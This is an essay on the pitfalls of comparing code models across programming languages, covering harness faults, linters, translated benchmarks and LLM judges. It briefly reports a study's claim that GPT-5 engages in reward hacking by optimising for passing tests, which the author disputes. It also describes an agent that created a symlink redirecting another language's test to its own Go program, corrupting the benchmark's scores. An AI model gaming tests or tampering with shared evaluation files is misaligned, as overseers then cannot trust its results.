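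A stricter test could tell the two methods apart by calling each one, adding an item to the original list, and only then reading the pages. With `yield return`, the method doesn't start working until the caller reads the first page, so the new item appears, whereas a list built in advance would lack it. Such a test would make the feature compulsory, but it would also fail an answer that many C# programmers would accept.

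The language also affects what a test can check. Some Code2NL/NL2Code problems require the model to write documentation. A Python function's docstring is available while the program runs, so a hidden test can look for particular words in it. A C++ compiler discards comments. In one C++ instance, the whole reference answer is a comment describing a class for financial instruments, and a program with an empty comment would compile and behave identically. The C++ version of this task can therefore be much easier to pass than the Python version, although writing a good description is equally hard in both.

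Sometimes the tests check code that the model didn't write. In one Python instance, the task was to add a one-line comment, but the tests look for phrases in a docstring that was already before the cursor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed by copying a function from after the cursor instead.

The Java instance about creating only one copy of an object has a similar problem. A common solution checks whether the object exists, takes a lock, checks again and then creates the object. The variable holding the object must be `volatile`, or another thread might use the object before it is complete. This happens so rarely that an ordinary test would almost never catch it, so the hidden test checks for the keyword using reflection, which lets a Java program inspect its own classes. The check would enforce an important Java idiom if the model had to declare the variable itself, but the code it receives already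 includes `volatile`, so nearly every answer passes.

A test can also penalise good style. In a TypeScript Low Context instance, the model has to write a function, `pipeline`, that passes a value through a series of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate type signatures for one, two and three steps, so the compiler could check that each step's output fits the next step's input. Kumarappan and colleagues call this a TypeScript best practice. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted any number of steps and, like the reference answer, used the type `any`, which switches off most type checking. A hidden test then called `pipeline(1)` with no steps. Claude's signatures required at least one step, so its program didn't compile and it failed, while DeepSeek passed.

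The code before the cursor only defines two types, and nothing in them indicates that a pipeline with zero steps should be allowed. One could still defend the test, because an empty pipeline is a natural edge case and Claude could have covered it with one more signature. This problem wouldn't arise in JavaScript, where functions accept any number of arguments, so in TypeScript a model can lose points by using its knowledge of types.

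### Measuring style directly

Researchers usually check whether code is idiomatic by running a linter, a program that looks for violations of a language's conventions without running the code. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) did this for functional programming, which builds programs from functions that don't change existing data. The more common imperative style uses commands that update variables step by step.

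They took 721 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job-interview questions, and had three OpenAI models solve them in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java. Haskell and OCaml are functional languages, Scala supports both styles, and Java was the imperative baseline. Each model had one attempt per problem. Lang and colleagues counted a correct answer as "clean" if the language's linters had no complaints at all. They also searched the code in the three functional languages for imperative patterns. These are the results for the two newer models:

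| | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, GPT-4o | 27.2% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Pass@1, GPT-5 | 42.3% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Correct answers that are clean, GPT-4o | 46% | 61% | 77% | 63% |
| Correct answers that are clean, GPT-5 | 45% | 44% | 57% | 51% |
| Code with imperative patterns, GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 88% | – |
| Code with imperative patterns, GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 94% | – |

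GPT-5, run with reasoning switched off, solved many more problems than GPT-4o, but a smaller share of its correct answers were clean. Lang and colleagues see this as a sign of "reward hacking", where a model optimizes for passing tests at the expense of everything else.

I don't think the figures support that conclusion yet.

The two models' shares of clean answers come from different sets of problems, because GPT-5 also solved harder ones, and longer programs can trigger more linter warnings. In OCaml, GPT-4o had 261 correct answers, of which about 159 were clean, while GPT-5 had 376, of which about 165 were clean. In Scala, the number of clean answers rose from about 216 to 239. GPT-5 wrote slightly more clean solutions than GPT-4o, along with many correct but untidy ones. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved would show whether GPT-5's style is worse than GPT-4o's.

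Lang and colleagues also had the models revise their answers. When GPT-5 received the linters' warnings and instructions for fixing common problems, its clean share in OCaml rose from 44% to 91%. A general request to improve the answer raised it to 87%, so GPT-5 evidently knew most of the OCaml conventions but didn't follow them unprompted. In Scala, the linters' warnings and the instructions raised the share only from 57% to 60%.

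Adaptation also affects comparisons of the clean shares across languages, because each linter has its own rules. Most complaints about OCaml code came from a formatting tool and concerned things like redundant semicolons and parentheses. In Scala, the most frequent complaint (236 cases) was the use of `return`, which Scala programmers avoid because it is imperative. So the 44% in OCaml and the 57% in Scala don't measure the same thing. The search for imperative patterns has a similar weakness. In Haskell it counted manual `let` bindings, which name an intermediate value and are ordinary in functional code, so the 88% is probably too high.

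Studies of Rust mostly use its official linter, Clippy. *Beyond Source Code* (2026), which evaluates translations from C to Rust, counts Clippy warnings per line of the original C program. Dividing by the length of the Rust code instead would give a longer translation a better score for the same number of warnings. The paper leaves out Clippy's "pedantic" rules, which are a matter of opinion, and separately counts uses of `unsafe`, the keyword that allows operations whose safety the Rust compiler can't check.

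Linter warnings only partly match what programmers think of code. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) cites earlier research in which human graders gave slightly lower marks to code with more warnings. The benchmark therefore combines the linter Clippy with a structured review by people, although reviewers can be inconsistent. Language models are not yet a good substitute for the reviewers. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 in Java and only 0.02 in Python.

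The same review reports a correlation of just 0.075 between correctness and structural quality on a set of C# tasks, so Pass@1 can't be used to measure structural quality. Idiomatic code also isn't better in every respect. *Automated Refactoring of Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2025) describes earlier work in which Python idioms had no consistent effect on speed.

Linter results would be easier to interpret if the linters were also run on code by experienced programmers. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compares automatic translations of seven small Unix programs with human translations of the same programs. Researchers could likewise compare models' answers with experts' in every language of a benchmark. If the experts' answers were clean 50% of the time in Haskell and 95% of the time in OCaml, GPT-5's shares of 45% and 44% would mean that it writes almost as cleanly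 as the experts in Haskell but much less cleanly in OCaml.

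## Libraries, build tools and graders that differ by language

The steps a harness takes before running tests, such as installing libraries and finding a compiler, differ by language. Correct code can still lose points because a package is missing or a compiler is too old, and this may happen more often in one language than in another.

### When a library has no counterpart

A standard library comes with its language, but the selection of third-party libraries depends on what volunteers and companies have written. Some popular Python libraries have no equivalent in Java or C++.

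*TransLibEval* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which models translate short programs that use third-party libraries between Python, Java and C++. Xue and colleagues chose 53 widely used Python libraries, such as NumPy for numerical work and Beautiful Soup for reading web pages, and wrote four tasks for each. Engineers then translated the 212 tasks into Java and C++ by hand, looking for a library in each language that does the same job. Xue and colleagues dropped 12 tasks because the engineers couldn't agree on a translation, which left 200. spaCy, a library for analysing text, had no Java or C++ equivalent, and the interfaces of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, differed too much between languages.

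Excluding tasks that depend on language-specific libraries makes the remaining tasks easier to compare, but it also removes the ones on which the languages differ most. A company that wants to move a spaCy program to Java can't learn from the benchmark whether a model would write a simpler replacement or import a Java library that doesn't exist.

To use equivalent tests in all three languages, Xue and colleagues also restricted inputs and outputs to simple types such as numbers and text. A NumPy task therefore can't take or return an array, although NumPy is mainly for working with arrays.

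Seven models, released between 2023 and early 2025, translated the programs in all six directions. This table gives the share of translations that passed all their tests:

| Direction | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python | 60.5% | 73.0% |
| Java to Python | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| C++ to Java | 28.1% | 38.5% |
| Java to C++ | 16.6% | 27.5% |
| Python to C++ | 16.1% | 29.0% |
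| Python to Java | 13.5% | 18.0% |

The same models succeeded more than 78% of the time in almost every translation direction on an older set of tasks without third-party libraries. On average, their success rate was 61% lower on TransLibEval. Libraries probably don't account for the whole drop, because TransLibEval's programs are also longer, averaging 41 lines compared with 12 in the older set.

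Xue and colleagues classified 4,831 of GPT-4o's failed cases, and about 80% of the errors involved libraries. Usually GPT-4o called the wrong function or chose the wrong library. In about one in eight errors, it kept the original language's library, for example by importing NumPy in a Java program.

A task tests different skills when the target language has no convenient library for it. Xue and colleagues give the example of AES encryption, which takes a single library in Python but may take several libraries or some code written from scratch in C++. Reviewers checked 756 translations by hand and found that models used suitable libraries in 57.9% of translations into Python but only 37.3% of those into C++. A C++ score therefore combines knowledge of libraries with the ability to manage without them. Passing the tests doesn't show which one a model used, so a model could pass with home-made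 encryption that security engineers would reject.

Some of the counterparts may also be loose matches. Xue and colleagues list Crypto++, an encryption library, as an example for language processing in C++, and Lucene, a text-search engine, as an example for graphics in Java. These could be misprints, since the same list puts the Java library Guava under Python. If they aren't, some tasks changed subject when they were adapted to another language.

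### Leaving the choice of library to the model

Arjun Guha, a computer scientist, avoided having to find counterparts to Python libraries in other languages. According to the project documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *BigCodeBench-MultiPL* page, he started with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries. One model rewrote each task so that the program reads and prints text, and another removed references to Python from the descriptions.

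Suppose a task is to calculate the average salary in each department. In the original version, the tests might pass a table from the Python library pandas to a Python function. In the rewritten version, the program reads the table as plain text and prints the averages. The tests can stay in Python even if the program is in Julia or Fortran, because they check only the printed text.

About 75% of the problems passed their own tests after one attempt at rewriting them. Keeping only those would probably exclude more of the tasks that are hard to express as text, such as drawing a chart.

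Each language needs a container, a packaged environment with its compiler and libraries. Guha recommends that whoever adds a language have a model, preferably the best one for that language, write programs in it, and then install the libraries those programs try to import. This is practical for a rare language, where the benchmark's author may not know the popular packages. But it favours models that tend to use the same libraries as the one that wrote those programs. If that model reads JSON files with one Julia package and another model uses a different one, the other model's programs will fail even if they are otherwise correct.

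The salary task also takes a different amount of work in each language. R has a built-in function for averaging by group, while a Fortran programmer would probably have to split the lines of text and keep the running totals by hand. The scores would show whether a model can do the task in Fortran, but they would be of little use for comparing its knowledge of R libraries with its knowledge of Fortran libraries, because the Fortran program may not use any.

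DevBench avoids some of these difficulties now that Kumarappan and colleagues base its C++ API problems on the standard library, because the harness has less to install. The subjects still differ between languages because their standard libraries differ. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, has built-in cryptography, and DevBench's JavaScript problems use it. C++ has no standard cryptography library, so a C++ problem on the same subject would need a third-party one.

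### How a correct answer can fail to run

DevBench's harness joins the prefix, the model's completion, the suffix and the hidden tests into one program and runs it, using a method that depends on the language. The last column of this table lists ways a correct answer could fail, not failures that Kumarappan and colleagues observed.

| Language | How the harness runs an answer | How a correct answer could fail |
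|---|---|---|
| Python | Runs it, installs missing packages with pip and tries again | The package has a different name in pip than in the code (`cv2` is `opencv-python`) |
| Java | Compiles it directly, or with the build tool Gradle if it detects outside libraries | The harness doesn't recognise a library and compiles without it |
| JavaScript | Runs it in Node.js, with up to five attempts to install missing packages through npm | npm installs a newer version of a package whose functions have changed |
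| TypeScript | Compiles it to JavaScript, then does the same | Type definitions for a package are missing, so the compiler rejects working code |
| C# | Builds it for .NET 6.0, with outside packages from NuGet | The code uses features newer than .NET 6.0 |
| C++ | Looks for a compiler and works out the libraries from the `#include` lines | A library is in a folder that the harness doesn't search |

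Each run also has a time limit. In the instructions for the earlier version, Kumarappan and colleagues set it at 60 seconds for Java and 30 seconds for the other languages, including C#, which also has to build a project and may have to download packages. They ran the programs on a laptop and report about 15 minutes per model. Five answers to each of 1,800 problems make 9,000 programs, so about ten would have had to finish every second. Unless the 15 minutes covers only some of these, many programs must have run at the same time, and a slow build could have timed out only because it was sharing the processor.

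The .NET version is a more specific concern. Microsoft released .NET 6 in 2021 and ended support for it in 2024. A model trained on recent code might write a list of numbers like this:

```csharp
int[] primes = [2, 3, 5, 7];
```

C# has allowed these square brackets only since 2023. A project for .NET 6.0 uses an older version of the language by default, so this line would stop the whole program from compiling, although the program would run on a current installation.

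The same prompt can also affect languages differently. DevBench marks where the model's code belongs with the line `#TODO: Your Code Here`. This line is a comment in Python, so leaving it in does no harm, but it is an error in each of the other five languages. The prompt includes examples of how to replace the marker properly. Kumarappan and colleagues chose this format after finding that formatting problems could make a model's results vary considerably from one prompt to another.

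Kumarappan and colleagues ran every candidate problem with its reference answer before accepting it, which shows that the harness can run C# programs. This check covers only the libraries and language features that the reference answers use, and it doesn't test whether the harness extracts code correctly from a model's reply.

Programs can also interfere with one another. DevBench gives each run its own temporary folder and deletes it afterwards. Luu's *What's the best programming language for coding agents?* describes a public comparison of languages in which one agent's files affected later results. One test failed because it tried to run a program at a path that didn't exist. The agent working in Go then created a symlink, a file that redirects to another file, from the missing path to its own program. From then on, that test ran the Go program, whichever language the benchmark was scoring.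 The benchmark's author drew conclusions from Rust's failures, but Luu points out that the benchmark had scored Rust before the Go agent created the link.

Grading a deliberately broken program in each language would have exposed this fault, because the broken programs graded after Go's would have passed the test. Scoring the languages in a different order would also have exposed it.

### The C# scores

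In DevBench, Claude Opus 4.7 has a Pass@1 of 9.9% in C# and between 41.5% and 54.1% in the other five languages. This gap is too large to be due to chance, since with 300 problems the 95% interval for 9.9% runs from about 6.5% to 13%, and the interval for 41.5% starts at about 36%. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0.0%, failing all 1,500 attempts.

Kumarappan and colleagues interpret the low C# scores as evidence that the models are worse at C#. *SWE-Sharp-Bench*, by Mhatre, Bajpai and colleagues, provides some independent support. It contains 150 tasks from 17 C# projects. The same agents solved about 70% of Python tasks of the same type and clearly fewer of the C# ones. The C# tasks may have been harder, since they come from different projects, but it would be surprising if the models were as good at C# as at Python.

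Mistral's other C# results are harder to explain by a lack of skill. Its average similarity to the reference answers is 0.00, which is what one would expect from empty text. Two programs that fill the same gap nearly always share some variable names and keywords. Even the two Java answers that turn "helloWorld" into "hello-world" by completely different methods had a similarity of 0.124. In the earlier version of DevBench, Ministral 3B, a much smaller model from the same company, averaged 0.49 in C#.

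Yet the LLM judge, a language model that grades answers by reading them, gave Mistral's C# answers an average of 9.26 out of 10. A judge would be unlikely to give empty answers such a score. The simplest explanation for both numbers is that the judge received Mistral's code, but the scripts that calculate similarity and run the tests didn't.

This is an inference from the published numbers, and Kumarappan and colleagues report no such fault. But it could happen in C# alone, for example through the labels on code blocks. Models often put code in a block that starts with a label for the language, usually `cpp` for C++ and `csharp` for C#. DevBench's files use `cpp` and `c_sharp`, so a script that looked for those names would find the C++ code and miss the C# code.

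A fault in extracting code explains Claude's 9.9% less well, because some of its answers passed. If Claude could solve 45% of the C# problems, the harness would have had to mark nearly four out of five of its correct answers as wrong. That could happen if Claude usually replied in a format that the harness couldn't handle, or often used features newer than .NET 6.0. It's also possible that Mistral's score comes from a fault and Claude's mostly from real difficulty with C#.

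### How to find out

Anyone can investigate this, because Kumarappan and colleagues have released all the completions, the judge's scores and the scoring scripts. The quickest check is to open the files with Mistral's C# completions. If they are empty, the 0.0% does not measure Mistral's ability. If they contain ordinary C# code, either the code is wrong or the fault is in a later step.

Someone would have to sort Claude's failures by cause. Programs that compile but return wrong results point to the model, or to harder problems. A program could fail to compile because of a real mistake, a leftover marker, a missing package or a feature that .NET 6.0 lacks. One could then correct the formatting, build the programs with a current version of .NET and run the tests again. If Claude's score rose from 9.9% to about 45%, the pipeline would have caused most of the gap. A rise to only 12% would support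 Kumarappan and colleagues.

The other five languages would need the same repairs. Otherwise C# would have a more forgiving harness, and the comparison would be unfair in the opposite direction. This would also affect the models' overall ranking, because C# makes up a sixth of the average.

### A judge with a different scale in each language

An LLM judge doesn't need compilers or packages, so it might avoid these problems. DevBench uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to give each completion up to five points for relevance to the surrounding code and up to five for helpfulness. The judge isn't told which model wrote the completion.

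Kumarappan and colleagues first adjusted the judge's instructions using 10,000 completions that developers had accepted, edited or rejected. They then had three people score 450 other completions, 75 per language, and compared these scores with the judge's. The Spearman correlation was 0.81 overall and ranged from 0.74 in C# to 0.87 in Python. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.6 to 0.83 for C# and 0.8 to 0.92 for Python, so the judge is probably somewhat less reliable in C#, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

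These correlations show that the judge ranks completions in roughly the same order as people do, but not that a 7 in one language means the same as a 7 in another. Suppose people give three answers 4, 6 and 8 points in both C++ and JavaScript. If the judge gives them 4, 6 and 8 in C++ but 1, 3 and 5 in JavaScript, its correlation with people is 1 in both languages, even though its JavaScript average is three points too low.

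Something like this may have happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The judge gave it 9.70 in C++ and 5.42 in JavaScript, although its Pass@1 was nearly the same in both. In the earlier version of DevBench, which tested different models and used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, no model's scores differed by more than 1.22 points between any two languages.

The judge might be stricter in JavaScript, or DeepSeek's JavaScript answers might have had a fault that the tests don't detect, such as unnecessary code after the solution. The other models' scores can help distinguish these explanations, because a stricter judge should lower every model's JavaScript scores, while a fault in DeepSeek's answers should lower only DeepSeek's.

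One could also use the 450 completions scored by people to estimate the judge's bias in each language, by subtracting the average human score from the average judge score. If the judge's scores were 0.2 points too high in C++ and 3 points too low in JavaScript, that would explain most of DeepSeek's gap. This would take little work because the scores already exist, but the 75 completions per language are spread over nine models, so only about eight are DeepSeek's. To check the judge's bias on DeepSeek, people would have to score more of its answers.

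The judge and the human scorers disagreed strongly on 50 of the 450 completions. In six of these, the code was correct but used an unconventional idiom. That is only 1.3% of the sample, but such cases might be more common in some languages than in others. C++ programmers, for example, still use styles from several decades, so a judge biased toward one of them would misjudge good code more often in C++ than in a language with a single dominant style.

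## Giving every language the same problem

DevBench's problems differ from one language to the next, so a low C# score may mean only that the C# problems are harder. A parallel benchmark avoids this by posing the same problems in every language. Its makers can either translate the code surrounding each problem or ask for complete programs that only read and print text, so that very little needs translating.

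### Translating everything except the solution

MultiPL-E, which Cassano and colleagues released in 2022, has a translator for each of its 18 languages. Hidden tests check only what a function does, so a benchmark can grade Rust or R answers without a reference solution in those languages. Each translator therefore converts only the function's first line, its types, the comment that describes the task, and the tests. That takes about 200 lines of code per language, far less than a full Python-to-Rust translator would need.

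The HumanEval problem about the largest negative and smallest positive number shows what the translators have to decide. In Python, the first line and one of the tests look like this:

```python
def largest_smallest_integers(lst: List[int]) -> Tuple[Optional[int], Optional[int]]:

assert largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

`Optional[int]` means a whole number or `None`. Rust keeps plain numbers and optional numbers strictly apart, and an optional number is either `None` or a number wrapped in `Some`. The Rust version is roughly:

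```rust
fn largest_smallest_integers(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>)

assert_eq!(largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
```

The translator has to turn Python's `1` into `Some(1)`, because a test with a plain `1` wouldn't compile and every answer would fail. It does this based on the types in the first line. The MBPP problems have no types, so Cassano and colleagues inferred them from the values in the tests.

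A Python list can be translated into R as a vector, which holds values of one type and can't contain other vectors, or as an R list, which can hold anything. Lists would be the safer translation, but R programmers use vectors much more, and Cassano and colleagues wanted the prompts to look like the R code that models had seen in training. The input becomes the vector `c(2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7)`. The expected result has to be a list, `list(NULL, 1)`, because R drops `NULL` from vectors, so `c(NULL, 1)` is just `1`. Many R programmers would instead return `c(NA, 1)`, using R's usual marker for missing data. That answer would fail, though the examples in the prompt do show the expected form.

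Tests must also use the right kind of equality for each language. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, which programmers call deep equality. In JavaScript, `[1, 2] === [1, 2]` is false, because the operator checks whether both sides are the same object in memory. A test translated literally with `===` would reject every correct list, so the JavaScript tests call a library function that compares the contents.

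The translators also adjust the comments. For Perl, "dictionary" becomes "hash" and "return True" becomes "return 1", since Perl has traditionally had no separate true and false values.

### What translation changes or leaves out

Cassano and colleagues measured how much such decisions matter by changing some of them and running Codex again on the HumanEval problems:

| Language | Change to the prompt | Effect on Pass@1 |
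|---|---|---|
| Perl | Leave out the lines that name the function's arguments | −8 points |
| PHP | Use a multi-line comment instead of single-line ones | −3.1 points |
| TypeScript | Replace precise types with `any` | −2.5 points |
| Racket | Use a multi-line comment instead of single-line ones | +1.9 points |

The problem and the tests are the same in each case, so a gap of two or three points between languages could come from the translator's choice of comment style.

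The choice of source problems also affected the comparison. On HumanEval, Codex scored 45.9% in Python and 2.3 points more in JavaScript, a difference well within chance. Its C++, Scala and TypeScript scores also did not differ significantly from its Python score. On MBPP, which the same translators had processed, Codex did significantly better in Python than in every other language. Cassano and colleagues note that their MBPP prompts lack sample inputs and outputs, which help more in some languages than in others. Codex may also have seen MBPP's Python solutions in training.

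Some problems can't be translated. Cassano and colleagues dropped three HumanEval problems because the prompts contain Python helper functions. Up to five more are missing in languages such as Rust and C++ because those problems use types such as `Any`, which accepts every kind of value. The tests can pass only plain data, such as numbers, text and lists, to a function. This rules out problems that require passing one function to another, a very common practice in JavaScript. The benchmark leaves out C and SQL because they lack natural counterparts to Python's data types.

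The problem sets therefore differ slightly, with 161 problems in Python, 158 in Java and 156 in Rust. Solving all five problems missing in Rust would raise a model's Python score by up to about three points. Scoring every language on only the problems they all share would remove this difference.

### Translation errors in a single language

A parallel benchmark works only if the translations are correct, because translation mistakes in one language look like a model's weakness in that language. In *SwiftEval*, Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova examined the Swift parts of several translated benchmarks. They found that in MBXP, another set of translated Python problems, the translations into languages such as Java and JavaScript had been carefully checked by hand, while those into Swift, Ruby and C++ often hadn't been and contained numerous errors.

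In HumanEval-XL, 27% of the Swift problems use arguments of type `AnyHashable`, which can hold a number, a string or almost anything else. A function that adds two numbers must therefore first check that it has received numbers. Swift also has optional values, much like Rust's, but the translations don't use them and require the string "none" where a Swift programmer would return `nil`.

MultiPL-E fared better, but it had eight Swift HumanEval problems that no model solved in Petrukha and colleagues' experiments. One reason was an argument called `operator`, which is a reserved word in Swift. Another was that Python rounds a number exactly between two whole numbers to the even one, so 8.5 becomes 8, while Swift's `round` gives 9. The tests contain Python's answers, so a Swift function that follows the instructions fails. About 10% of the Swift MBPP problems had faults involving tuples. One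 asks for a list of any length to be converted to a tuple, which is impossible in Swift because a tuple's size is fixed in advance.

Eight unsolvable problems out of about 160 lower the highest possible score by five points. A model that solved every solvable problem would score 100% in Python and 95% in Swift, and a reader might conclude that it was slightly worse at Swift.

Petrukha and colleagues then wrote 28 Swift problems by hand. GPT-4o scored 88.9% on them, close to its 90.3% on HumanEval in Python, but DeepSeek Coder Instruct 6.7B fell from 78.6% to 17.5%. About 85% of all failed answers didn't compile. Translation errors can't explain the drop, because these problems weren't translated. But the drop doesn't measure the effect of Swift alone, since the problems also differ, and some models may have memorised HumanEval's solutions.

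Another way to check translations is to compare two of the same benchmark. Dandamudi and Rodríguez-Pérez (2024), in *A Preliminary Study of Multilingual Code Language Models for Code Generation Task*, tested PolyCoder, an open model from 2022, on MultiPL-E's version of HumanEval and on HumanEvalSynthesize, which people had translated by hand. These are the Pass@1 scores of the largest PolyCoder model:

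| | Python | JavaScript | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPL-E | 5.56% | 5.16% | 5.63% | 2.30% |
| HumanEvalSynthesize | 6.10% | 2.44% | 1.22% | 3.05% |

Java ranks first in one translation and last in the other, while Rust moves from last to second. The model is so weak that very few problems decide the order. In the hand translation, a score of 1.22% means it solved two of the 164 problems, and 3.05% means it solved five. The two benchmarks were also run on different harnesses, so the translations may not account for all of the difference. A convincing comparison would require running both translations on one harness, with a model that solves around half the problems, and examining the problems it solves in only one translation.

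### Programs that read and print text

Translators need types, data structures and equality functions because the tests call the model's function directly. Guha's rewritten BigCodeBench tasks avoid this need because the model writes a complete program that reads and prints text.

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) did the same with LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that keeps adding problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. LiveCodeBench records each problem's release date, so researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. Multi-LCB poses the problems in 12 languages: Python, C++, Java, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala.

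AtCoder and Codeforces problems already work with text. LeetCode asks for a function and supplies Python starter code, so Ivanova and colleagues wrote a converter for its examples and tests. In one problem, the inputs are a list of enemies' energies, `[3, 2, 2]`, and the player's current energy, `2`. The converter turns them into two lines:

```
3 2 2
2
```

A correct program prints `3`. The prompts differ only in the name of the language, and the harness only needs a way to compile and run programs in each one. Ivanova and colleagues looked through about 500 tasks and found none in which a language's peculiarities caused an inconsistency. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) includes a related benchmark that uses the same format for rarer languages such as Lua, Julia and Fortran.

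The format adds a small task of its own, since every program has to turn text into data. In Python, reading the list takes one line:

```python
energies = list(map(int, input().split()))
```

In Rust, it takes several:

```rust
let mut line = String::new();
std::io::stdin().read_line(&mut line).unwrap();
let energies: Vec<i64> = line.split_whitespace()
    .map(|x| x.parse().unwrap())
    .collect();
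```

Ivanova and colleagues found that programs in Java, C# and Go crashed far more often than Python ones, and they suspect that reading the input is a major cause. Printing can also cause trouble, because a true value appears by default as `True` in Python, `true` in JavaScript and `1` in C++, and a model has to match the form in the sample output. Many professional Java programmers rarely write code that reads numbers from a command line, so a Java score partly reflects a skill that matters little in their work.

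### The results, and what shared problems rule out

Ivanova and colleagues ran 24 open models ten times each on problems from February to May 2025. Here are four of them in six of the languages:

| Pass@1 | Python | C++ | Java | C# | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 66.5% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
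| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

Qwen3-235B Thinking is the best of the four models in Python, but two of the others beat it by 15 points or more in Rust, so the Python scores are a poor guide to choosing among them for a Rust project.

The most extreme case is OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which scores close to DeepSeek-R1 in Python but solves almost nothing in Rust. The problems are the same in both languages, so a difference in difficulty between the problem sets can't explain the gap. The score doesn't show whether the model wrote faulty Rust or ignored the instruction and wrote Python, but either would make the model nearly useless to a Rust programmer.

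Shared problems also make the gaps between languages more precise. The recent set contains 131 problems, judging by the steps between its published scores. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B solved 93 of them in Python and 71 in Scala, a gap of 17 points. If each language had its own 131 problems, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±12 points. With shared problems, only those solved in one language but not the other add uncertainty. If the model solved 24 problems only in Python and 2 only in Scala, the standard error of the gap would be

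√(24 + 2 − 22²/131) / 131 ≈ 0.036,

where 22 is the difference between 24 and 2, and the interval would shrink to about ±7 points.

### What shared problems leave open

Ivanova and colleagues checked the conversion by comparing 17 of their Python scores with published results for the same models. The typical difference was about three points, which they take as evidence that the conversion doesn't make Python problems harder. However, 16 of the 17 scores were lower than the published ones. Random variation alone would put about half of them above, so something in the set-up probably lowers scores a little, though the gap may only reflect model makers publishing their best runs. If the conversion is the cause, the drop could be larger in languages where reading text takes more code, and there are no published scores to compare with in those languages.

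The compilers may matter more. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66% and 72% in ten languages and much lower only in C# and Scala. The paper's appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, which came out in 2016, and for C# it lists Mono, an older alternative to Microsoft's .NET, although the main text gives .NET 8. A model trained on recent Scala might convert text to a number like this:

```scala
val n = "42".toIntOption
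```

Scala gained `toIntOption` in 2019, so the 2016 compiler would reject the whole program. DeepSeek-R1 lost only about four points in Scala, perhaps because it writes in an older style. Compiling GPT-OSS-120B's failed programs with a current version of Scala would show how much of the gap comes from the compiler.

Every program also has six seconds per test, whatever its language. A slow method that takes half a second in C++ might take 20 or 30 seconds in Python, so a Python programmer has to find a faster method for the same problem. Yet Ivanova and colleagues saw more timeouts in Java, Rust and Go than in Python. They attribute these to inefficient programs, but the harness could also contribute. The commands in the paper's overview diagram, such as `rustc main.rs`, don't turn on compiler optimisation. If the harness uses them in this form, Rust programs would run many times slower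 than normal.

Models may also have memorised solutions in some languages and not in others. Contest participants publish many more solutions in C++ and Python than in Scala. Ivanova and colleagues report signs of contamination that differ by language, though their results are ambiguous. Qwen3-32B solved 77.5% of all 1,055 problems in Python but only 57.6% of the recent ones, a drop of 20 points. In Rust, it went from 51.4% to 40.1%, a drop of 11 points. The larger drop in Python could mean that the model had memorised more Python solutions. But newer problems may simply be harder, and the two scores fell by similar proportions, 26% and 22%. Using recent problems reduces this concern if a model's training ended before they came out. For GPT-OSS-120B, the listed cutoff is 5 August 2025, after the last problem came out. OpenAI released the model that day, so the real cutoff must be earlier,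 but the list doesn't show whether it came before the recent problems.

Even without any of these faults, a parallel benchmark can contain only what its languages have in common. A contest program runs once, prints an answer and exits. A Rust solution can copy all its data and never deal with Rust's distinctive ownership rules, and a C# solution needs no web framework or database. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't cover work such as using APIs or repairing old code. DevBench's C++ problems on smart pointers could not become Multi-LCB problems, because a Python programmer has no reason to use a smart pointer. GPT-OSS-120B's equal scores in Python and Rust therefore show that it can express the same algorithms in both, but they are weak evidence that it could maintain a Rust web server as well as a Python one.

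### Building the same program in every language

Small problems are also a weak basis for comparing languages. Luu criticises a popular comparison that ranked languages by how many tokens (word fragments) a model needs to write a solution. It found a 2.6-fold difference between C and Clojure, but the tasks took only about 109 tokens in Clojure. Printing the answer can be most of the work in such small tasks, and Luu argues that the results don't carry over to larger programs.

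Building a large program from scratch is a more demanding parallel task that suits agents. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a benchmark of this kind, MultiLangBench, in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. Low-resource languages, such as COBOL and Fortran, have little public code for models to learn from. The benchmark covers 20 languages and requires the model to build the database engine SQLite from scratch. A database engine works well as a parallel task because it receives commands as text and returns rows of data, whatever language it is written in.

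Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* that the model passed 87.4% of the tests on average. Pass@1 differs because it gives no credit to an answer that fails even one test. In *NL2Repo-Pro*, a benchmark in which agents build whole libraries, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that the share of passed tests can overstate how much of a program works. If 900 of 1,000 tests concern simple queries and 100 concern recovery after a crash, a database engine that loses all its data in a crash could still score 90%.

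An average over 20 languages can also hide complete failure in one of them. A model that scored 92% in 19 languages and 0% in the twentieth would average 87.4%. The task also isn't equally new in every language. SQLite's source code is public and in C, so a model has probably seen it, which should help more in a language close to C than in COBOL.

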